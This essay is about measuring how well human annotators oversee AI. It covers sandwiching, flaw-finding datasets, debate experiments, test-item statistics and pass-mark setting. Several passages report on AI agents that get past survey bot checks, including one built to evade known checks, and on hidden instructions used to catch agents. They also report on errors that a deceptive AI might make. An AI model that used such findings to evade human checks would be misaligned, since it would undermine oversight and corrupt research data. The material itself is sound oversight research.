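### Sandwiching

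Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses tasks that an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. Like people overseeing a more capable AI, the non-experts cannot be sure that any of their decisions are right, but in this test the experts can catch their mistakes.

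*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version that used published answer keys in place of experts. Some participants answered MMLU exam questions, which range from school to professional level. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a QuALITY story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model and another 100 alone. Every question had four options.

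| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became overconfident on the exam questions. Without help they were 54% confident on average and 57% accurate, and with the model they were 80% confident and 75% accurate. Even when the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of exam questions.

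Each task originally had five participants. The researchers excluded one from each task for outscoring the model without help, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions. Sandwiching requires people who do worse than the model on their own, so the questions did not suit these two. This is a problem for finding the best annotators, because they are the most likely to find the questions too easy. A tester would have to measure each person's unaided accuracy first and give the stronger ones harder questions.

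### How much of the gain was knowledge?

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations as part of their work on confirmation bias. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If skilful questioning had produced the gain, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Participants may instead have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

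Conversations may also have run longer because the questions were harder, so this pattern does not prove that participants deferred. On the story questions, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. If people know a share k of the answers and accept the model's answer to the rest, and the model is right on a proportion m of those, the pair's accuracy is

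k + (1 − k)m.

By the correction for guessing used earlier, a score of 57.2% on four-option questions is equivalent to knowing 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 57.2% of the others, the pair would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76,

almost exactly what the participants achieved. For the story questions, the result is 72% with the model's direct answers and 77% with the best prompting, compared with the actual 76.8%. The calculation probably flatters the strategy, because questions that people can't answer may be harder for the model too. But it shows that participants could have produced these scores without any ability to tell when the model was wrong.

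The human contribution shrinks as models improve. The pair's lead over the model alone is

k + (1 − k)m − m = k(1 − m).

With k at 43%, the lead is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, 11 points at 75% and 2 points at 95%. It disappears if the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. When Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their participants mostly could not answer, people who consulted the chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone.

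To measure annotators' judgement, a tester has to leave out questions they can already answer or adjust their scores for what they already know. Otherwise, an annotator who is good at trivia may score highly while accepting everything else the AI says.

### Work with known flaws

A tester can also show annotators a finished piece of reasoning and ask whether it is sound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of correct and flawed work for this purpose.

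| Collection | Contents | Source of the flaws | Who checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 GPT-4 answers to medical questions, 80% of them wrong | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per answer |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, each with a sound and a flawed solution | GPT-4 altered an expert's solution | The researchers |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a sound and a flawed solution | GPT-4 wrote drafts, most of which experts revised | 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates |
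| Python650 | 648 programming problems, about half with a faulty program | GPT-4 added bugs | Two programmers per program |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | AI models argued for both right and wrong answers | Two or three experts per sentence |

The experts who revised the science solutions tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. Each flawed solution also needed a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on where the reasoning went wrong.

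A trustworthy answer key was hard to make, even with experts. For the surgery arguments in CELS, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected to it and as ambiguous if only one did, which happened with a fifth of the sentences. The clinicians checking the medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. In Python650, programmers found faults in half of the AI-written explanations that reached the right verdict on a program.

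The experts may have deferred to the AI as well. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. On the later questions, one clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. A tester who wants an independent answer key should therefore collect the experts' answers before showing them the AI's.

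### How to score someone who looks for flaws

With these collections, a tester can score separately whether people notice that something is wrong and whether they find the actual error. Recchia and colleagues used both scores to compare AI models with human experts. Programmers correctly judged 92% of the explanations about programs, but they described the same error as another expert in only 60% of the flawed ones. The figure was 26% for explanations that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Some of these mismatches may come from differences in wording or opinion, since an AI model decided whether two descriptions matched.

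On the medical questions, a single clinician accepted 92% of GPT-4's correct answers but rejected only 44% of its flawed ones. Overall accuracy was 58%, whereas rejecting every answer would have scored 72%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was about 1.3 and the criterion was about 0.8, which indicates a clear reluctance to reject answers.

To test an annotator, a developer could mix 20 flawed solutions with 20 sound ones and ask the annotator to judge each one and, for any they reject, identify the first faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. Suppose two annotators each reject 16 of the flawed solutions and 4 of the sound ones. One finds the faulty step in 14 of the 16, and the other in only 5. Their verdicts score the same, but the second annotator seems to be rejecting solutions mostly on suspicion. If each solution had ten steps, a random guess at the faulty step would be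 right one time in ten.

Test designers can no longer safely assume that experts set the upper limit on performance. In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that the best AI model they tried, from 2025, described the right error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34% for the clinician. Planting errors helps because whoever plants an error knows where it is, even if no expert could find it. But somebody still has to confirm that the original work was sound, and the researchers warn that planted errors may differ from those a deceptive AI would make.

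### What debates reveal about their judges

Debate experiments can be set up so that the judge starts with almost no knowledge of which answer is right. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The table compares four experiments with human judges. In each, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

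| Experiment | Before or without help | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) | Near chance | 84% | 74% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 58% | 49% |

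Debate helped judges in all four experiments, but they did much better in the two oldest. In those, debaters could quote from a story the judges couldn't see, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so judges always had some evidence they could trust. In the 2025 experiment, debaters cited published sources about COVID-19. In the 2026 experiment, they argued about little-known scientific developments and had no hidden text to quote. These differences in evidence may explain part of the decline, but the 2026 researchers also arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

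Judges were better calibrated after debates than after hearing a single adviser. In 2023, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after single advisers. In 2025, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after single advisers. Judges who heard a single adviser in 2025 therefore did worse than if they had always answered 50%, which would score 0.25.

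The evidence is mixed on whether judges' confidence can identify their best judgements. In the 2026 experiment, judges who had seen a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, accuracy did not rise with confidence, so a developer would need to check whether it does for each new task.

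### Differences between judges

The better half of the 2023 judges were each right in at least 90% of their debates, though luck probably raised some of their scores. Khan and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment, selected their judges in advance. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well the trainees agreed with each other and explained their decisions. They deliberately avoided using correct answers to choose. Irving and Askell had hoped for a filter of this kind. However, the other nine people did not take part in the main experiment, so its results can't show whether they would have judged worse.

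The 68 judges in the 2025 experiment also responded differently to advice depending on whether they held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Sceptics resisted bad advice much more often and were only slightly less open to good advice. When a single adviser argued against an answer that a judge had initially got right, sceptics kept the right answer 60.9% of the time and mainstream judges 39.5%. When the adviser argued correctly against a wrong answer, 72.1% of sceptics and 77.5% of mainstream judges changed their minds. Each judge took part in several sessions, however, so the difference could reflect a few individuals.

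Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which judges chose the wrong answer and found that many mistakes came from poor habits. In 38% of these debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could reply. A tester could record some of these habits, for example by counting how often a judge decides before hearing a reply.

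A judge's score also depends on who is lying. In 2023, judges chose the right answer 60% of the time when human advisers argued for the wrong one, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did, probably because GPT-4 lied badly. The advisers who argue for wrong answers in a test should therefore be at least as persuasive as the AI the judge will oversee.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Passing such tests is useful evidence only if the skill carries over to questions without an answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why this is hard to establish for AI agents that carry out safety research, where some tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. A developer can train an agent on a similar task that people can check and hope the skill transfers, but can't measure the transfer without an answer key for the original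 task.

The same argument applies to annotators. Measuring how well a test predicts their accuracy on uncheckable questions would require correlating test scores with that accuracy, which nobody can calculate. There are also specific reasons to expect uncheckable questions to differ from checkable ones.

Training on human approval tends to leave the errors people are least likely to catch. Suppose 80% of an AI system's mistakes are of one kind, which an annotator catches 90% of the time, and the rest are of a second kind, which the annotator catches 20% of the time. The annotator catches 76% of the mistakes overall. If training then removes 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second, two-thirds of the remaining mistakes are of the second kind, and the annotator catches only 43% of all the remaining mistakes. The annotator would still score 76% on a test made from the earlier mistakes.

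Some tasks also require annotators to judge how pieces of evidence combine, a skill that tests on single answers don't measure. In the paper's example, ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same assumption, together they provide much less support than ten independent papers would. An annotator who checked each paper perfectly but missed the shared assumption could still be far too confident that the system is not scheming.

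Expert agreement is not a safe substitute for an answer key, because experts can agree and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. An 1880 test of scientific judgement that used expert opinion as its answer key would have penalised anyone who doubted the aether.

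Failing a test on checkable questions is more informative than passing one. Someone who overlooks planted errors in simple arguments is unlikely to find subtler ones in harder work, so a developer has good reason not to assign them that work. The tester can give those who pass several sets of questions in different subjects and of increasing difficulty. If the same annotators keep doing best as the questions get harder, the tester has some reason to expect them to stay ahead on slightly harder questions, but little reason to trust their scores on anything untested if the ranking changes with every new subject.

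The paper suggests two sources of test questions that more closely resemble the real problem. The first is tasks that are easy for a specialist to assess but hard for anyone else, as in sandwiching. The second is research completed after the AI model's training cutoff, so that the tester knows the outcome but it isn't in the training data. For example, an annotator could read the plans and early results of a completed project and judge, with the model's help, whether its main conclusion would hold up. The annotator would also have to be unfamiliar with the outcome, which rules out many of the specialists best able to judge the project.

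## What makes a test of annotators reliable, fair and hard to cheat?

A sample of the job is often the best test, but it takes work to build, and applicants have a reason to cheat on it. For example, a developer who needs annotators to check long AI answers for factual errors has to analyse the task, write test items, try them out, remove the bad ones, set a pass mark and retest people once they are working.

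### Analysing the task and writing the items

The developer starts by watching a few skilled annotators and noting what they have to do. The annotators pick out the claims that matter, find a trustworthy source, compare it with the answer, notice when two paragraphs contradict each other, and explain what is wrong. The test should require all of this and little else. If annotators never do arithmetic on the job, an item that depends on arithmetic will screen out people for lacking a skill they don't need.

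To write an item, the developer takes a real AI answer that a specialist has confirmed is sound and plants one error in it. Some of the flawed answers should sound very confident, because crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment reported the fewest factual errors in assertive text. Two other specialists then check each item independently, without the answer key. The test should also include some real AI mistakes, which may differ from planted ones.

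Suppose a test has 20 flawed answers and 20 sound ones, each on a different topic, and applicants have to point out each error. The developer can make a second form by swapping the sound and flawed versions for every topic, so applicants who share notes may have different forms. At five minutes per answer, either form takes more than three hours, so the developer should pay people to take it. Otherwise, those who can't afford to work unpaid may not apply.

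### Finding the bad items

The developer next tries the test on about 100 people who resemble the expected applicants, including some weak ones. A simple measure of how well an item separates strong people from weak ones is the discrimination index:

D = share of the top 27% who get it right − share of the bottom 27% who get it right.

For each flawed answer, the developer ranks people by how many errors they found in the other flawed answers. These pilot results are invented.

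| Planted error (invented data) | Found by all 100 | Found by top 27 | Found by bottom 27 | D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in a biography | 62 | 24 | 9 | 0.56 | Keep |
| Two paragraphs that contradict each other | 45 | 20 | 6 | 0.52 | Keep |
| Misquoted unemployment figure | 55 | 19 | 10 | 0.33 | Keep |
| Reference to a study that does not exist | 38 | 14 | 8 | 0.22 | Revise |
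| Paris described as the capital of Spain | 97 | 27 | 25 | 0.07 | Drop |
| "Wrong" dose of a medicine | 41 | 7 | 15 | −0.30 | Check the answer key |

The decisions follow rules that Robert Ebel proposed in 1965. An item with a D of at least 0.40 works well, one between 0.30 and 0.39 needs little or no revision, one between 0.20 and 0.29 needs revising, and one below 0.20 needs heavy rewriting or removal.

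The last item has a negative D because weak annotators did better on it than strong ones. Perhaps the item's writer used an old guideline, and the strong annotators looked up the dose and found it was correct. In that case the developer should correct the key before rescoring everyone.

With only 27 people in each group, D is imprecise. For the item about the non-existent study, D has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.26, so its true value could be anywhere from near zero to close to 0.5. A pilot this small can identify the worst items but cannot rank the rest.

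The developer should screen test items with sound answers separately from those with flawed answers. An annotator who is reluctant to report errors will do well on sound answers and badly on flawed ones, so ranking people by their total score could make good items of both kinds look bad.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a newer measure, the signed isotonic R². It compares an item, i, with every other item, j, and averages the results:

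fit of item i = average of s × R².

Here R² is the share of the variation in scores on item j that can be explained by a curve that never falls as scores on item i rise. The sign, s, is positive if people who do better on i tend to do better on j, and negative if they tend to do worse. The items with the lowest averages are the most suspicious. When answers are either right or wrong, a positive correlation of 0.4 between two items gives an R² of 0.4², or 0.16, so using a curve instead of a straight line changes the result only for items with partial credit.

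Hardy and colleagues tried the new measure on two tests that people had taken. One had 31 items, 7,780 test-takers and a single known bad item. The new measure ranked that item as the most suspicious, but so did most of the older measures. The other was a pilot of 20 school science items with 106 responses each. Reviewers had found some of these items ambiguous or off-topic. On the human tests, the new measure had a 98% chance of ranking a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one. The usual method, which correlates each item with the score on the rest of the test, had a 90% chance. With so few items, a few changes in rank could account for that gap.

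The measure can flag suspicious items, but reviewers still have to find out what is wrong with them. It also assumes that the items mostly measure one ability, and it does not show whether an item is unfair to a particular group.

How strictly to screen items depends on how many the developer can spare. *Determining Item Screening Criteria Using Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Bashkov and Clauser, 2019) notes that Ebel based his rules on experience rather than evidence, and that later experts disagree about the minimum. It suggests simulating tests under different rules and counting how many people each test would correctly pass or fail. A developer with few items might discard no more than 20% of them, while one doing dangerous work might require 95% of decisions to be correct.

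The developer can then estimate the reliability of the remaining items by splitting them into two similar halves. If people's scores on the halves correlate at 0.6, the full test has a reliability of about

2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

It is better to calculate this with a new group of people, because items chosen for doing well in one pilot usually do a little worse in the next.

### Setting the pass mark

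Any pass mark will admit some weak annotators and reject some good ones. If admitting a weak annotator costs W and rejecting a good one costs G, the developer should pass an applicant when

chance that the applicant is good > W / (W + G).

Suppose good annotators find 85% of planted errors, weak ones find 65%, and 60 of every 100 applicants are good. Passing a weak annotator costs the developer $900 in redone work, and rejecting a good one costs $300 for a replacement. The developer should therefore pass applicants who have more than a 75% chance of being good. On a test with 20 planted errors, an applicant who finds 16 has a 79% chance of being good, and one who finds 15 has a 55% chance, so the best pass mark is 16.

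The table gives the expected results for 100 applicants. The last column reverses the costs, which might be reasonable when good annotators are scarce and several people check each answer.

| Pass mark out of 20 | Good applicants rejected | Weak applicants admitted | Cost if W = $900 and G = $300 | Cost if W = $300 and G = $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.3 | 16.7 | $15,400 | $6,200 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 9.8 | $10,000 | $6,600 |
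| 16 | 10.2 | 4.7 | $7,300 | $10,600 |
| 17 | 21.1 | 1.8 | $7,900 | $19,600 |
| 18 | 35.7 | 0.5 | $11,100 | $32,300 |

Reversing the costs lowers the best pass mark from 16 to 14. In a safety audit where each weak annotator could do $9,000 of damage and G was still $300, the best mark would be 18, even though 60% of good applicants would fail. Whether a mark like the 27 out of 31 that Meta used for Llama 2 is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on the costs.

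Real applicants don't fall neatly into two groups, and the costs are guesses, so a developer should try several plausible figures to see how much they change the best pass mark. If they change it a lot, the developer can give people with borderline scores a second test. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, or people could pass by objecting to everything. The developer can set this limit in the same way.

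### Retesting during the work

Annotators can get better with practice, or become tired or careless, so the developer should keep mixing new test items into their ordinary work. But frequent retests can be unfair if annotators can lose their jobs over one bad result. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20 errors found, an annotator who finds 85% of errors on average will fail about 17% of the time. If the developer dismissed people after any failed monthly test, about two-thirds of these good annotators would be gone within six months. Combining the results of several months would avoid most of these mistaken dismissals.

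### Items people have seen before

Researchers have studied the effects of repeated exposure most closely with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a three-question test that includes the well-known bat-and-ball problem. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (Haigh, 2016), more than half of 142 online volunteers had seen at least one of the questions before. Those volunteers averaged 2.36 correct answers, compared with 1.48 for the others. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a smaller gap of 0.41 standard deviations among 2,272 people.

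Studies that followed the same people over time are more reassuring. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018), 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers took the test up to 25 times. They gained an average of only 0.024 correct answers per exposure, or about a quarter of a correct answer after ten. Their later scores predicted other measures as well as their earlier ones did. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) describes a study by Stagnaro and colleagues in which people's first and last scores correlated at 0.81.

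The two sets of results are partly compatible. People who remember the items may already have been better at such problems, and Stieger and Reips found that they were younger and better educated. Many others apparently see the bat-and-ball problem repeatedly without realising that their answer is wrong.

But prior exposure to the questions can still make a test worse. Woike found signs that some Mechanical Turk workers had memorised answers, and also wrote a version with new numbers, in which a golden bat and ball cost $5,000 together and the bat costs $4,000 more than the ball. Scores on this version correlated better with related measures than scores on the original did.

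The reassuring studies may not apply to hiring tests, because survey participants usually gain nothing from a correct CRT answer, while applicants could gain weeks of paid work. Woike points to a website for Mechanical Turk workers that listed CRT answers, and a hiring test could leak in the same way. The developer should draw each applicant's items from a large pool and keep adding new ones. If applicants start doing better on old items but not on new ones, the old items have probably leaked.

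### When someone else does the work

A test score is useful only if the person who earned it also does the work. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, at least one freelancer passed the qualifying test and then handed the work to someone else. The researchers allowed substitutes, so this was not cheating, but the qualifying test had not assessed the person who gave those answers.

If a developer allows annotators to have substitutes do their work, it can require the substitutes to take the test too. If it doesn't allow substitutes, it can check people's identity when they take the test and at unannounced times during the work. Recchia and colleagues had participants record their screens. Such recordings can show how someone researched an answer, but they may not show who was at the keyboard.

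### Answers written by AI

Crowd workers began using chatbots soon after they became widely available. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI when asked to summarise research abstracts. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. Both tasks involved writing, so the rate may differ for people who only choose labels.

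Asking people not to use AI reduces its use but doesn't eliminate it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), the estimated rate of AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use it and showed them the text as an image. Disabling copy and paste worked about as well as the image, but it also prevented the researchers from using pasted text as a sign of AI use. Among summaries that seemed to be human work, those by people who had received the direct request kept less of the essential information. Workers' own reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people whose speed or pasted text suggested they had used AI admitted it.

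AI agents can now complete whole surveys on their own. An agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood in 2025 avoided detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*.

Later experiments had more success in catching agents. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine kinds of agent through a survey 40 times each. Every kind failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all:

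- The three agents built entirely from free components always obeyed an instruction hidden from human readers, but never pasted text.
- Two commercial agents ignored the hidden instruction but tried to paste text every time.
- Two other commercial agents failed Google's reCAPTCHA check every time.
- Cloudflare's bot detection caught none of the nine.

Written answers distinguished AI agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The agents that ran on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity, and the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. Rilla and colleagues ran these tests in early 2026 with models such as GPT-4o, so newer agents may get past more of the checks.

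Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 checks on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. The best five looked for unnatural typing, knowledge that few people have, obedience to two kinds of hidden instruction, and failure on reCAPTCHA. Every agent that worked alone with ordinary instructions failed at least one of these five checks, but only 2.4% of the people did. When a person helped the agent, detection fell to 67% for one product.

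On seven survey platforms, the share of participants who failed at least one of the five checks ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents, found far fewer agents, flagging 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Those it flagged looked more like old-fashioned bots than modern AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and has not let outsiders examine the detector. Both studies suggest that where a developer recruits matters a lot.

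Cheating that would lose money on a survey could be profitable on a hiring test. The designer of one agent knew all the checks in advance, and the four that the designer tried to evade never caught the agent. Running it cost $6.23, so nobody would profit from using it on the survey, which paid $1. But Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $840 for 48 questions, and an applicant could easily afford $6.23 to get work like that. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend changing the checks regularly so that cheats cannot prepare for them.

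These checks may also miss people who read the question, ask a chatbot and type its answer themselves. Comparing their labels with other people's may not expose them either. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced human annotators one at a time with an AI model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. On film ratings, the change was small enough for them to treat the AI as equivalent to a person, but they could not establish this for political fact-checks.

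A developer could include errors in the test that leading AI systems miss but careful people can find, so that anyone who copied a chatbot would do badly. But such errors are becoming rare, and the best AI model tested with *FindTheFlaws* already outdid a clinician at describing the errors in medical answers. If annotators must work without AI, a short supervised test is safer. If they may use AI on the job, the test should allow it too, and the developer should check whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

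Nobody should lose a job because of one automated check. Suppose 1% of applicants use an AI agent, and the checks catch 90% of agents but also flag 2.4% of honest people. About 73% of the people flagged would be honest. Some individual checks are much worse, and more than 16% of the people tested in person failed them. Hidden instructions meant to catch AI agents could also catch blind applicants whose screen readers read the instructions aloud. A developer can give anyone who fails a check a supervised retest instead of rejecting them.

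### Strict selection or a broad pool?

A test can be unfair even if nobody cheats. Stieger and Reips found that education was the best predictor of a high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), followed by experience with similar puzzles. Such differences have a larger effect on relative pass rates when the pass mark is high. If the scores of people with and without puzzle experience follow bell curves 0.41 standard deviations apart, 34% of the inexperienced people will reach a mark that half of the experienced people reach. Fewer than 5% will reach a mark that only 10% of the experienced people reach.

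Language requirements can also exclude useful people. A strict English grammar test might reject a Somali nurse who could spot dangerous errors in health advice written in Somali. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, native-level English did not significantly predict how much probability people gave to the correct answers. This suggests that requiring native-level English may add little once people have shown they can do the task. It does not show that language is unimportant, because all the participants spoke English and had already qualified.

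The developer can look for unfair items by comparing people from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If one group does much worse on an item, that item may depend on something irrelevant, such as knowing the rules of baseball. This method cannot detect a bias that affects every item, because the scores used to match people would be biased too.

Strict selection is most justified when an answer can be right or wrong and few people can tell which. Ten people who can't read code can't replace one who can, and a missed error in a safety audit may do serious harm. But selection should be strict about the skill itself, not the applicant's education or accent.

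A broad pool of annotators is better when the labels are meant to represent what different people value or find offensive. In that case, a developer should check that people understand the instructions and pay attention, but should not reject them for disagreeing with staff. A reasoning test would be hard to justify, because someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong can still know whether a joke insults them.

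Even factual work can benefit from variety among annotators. If two top scorers find the same 80% of errors, hiring both finds no more errors than hiring one. Replacing one of them with someone who finds only 60% of errors, but catches half of those the remaining top scorer misses, raises the team's total to 90%. The developer could therefore choose people partly for what they add to the team.

In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a first study, then limiting the main study to participants who gave high-quality data. A developer hiring fact-checkers could open a paid trial to people from many countries and professions, then keep those who find real errors. For value judgements, the developer would need a different definition of quality, or the second stage would remove the variety that the first brought in.
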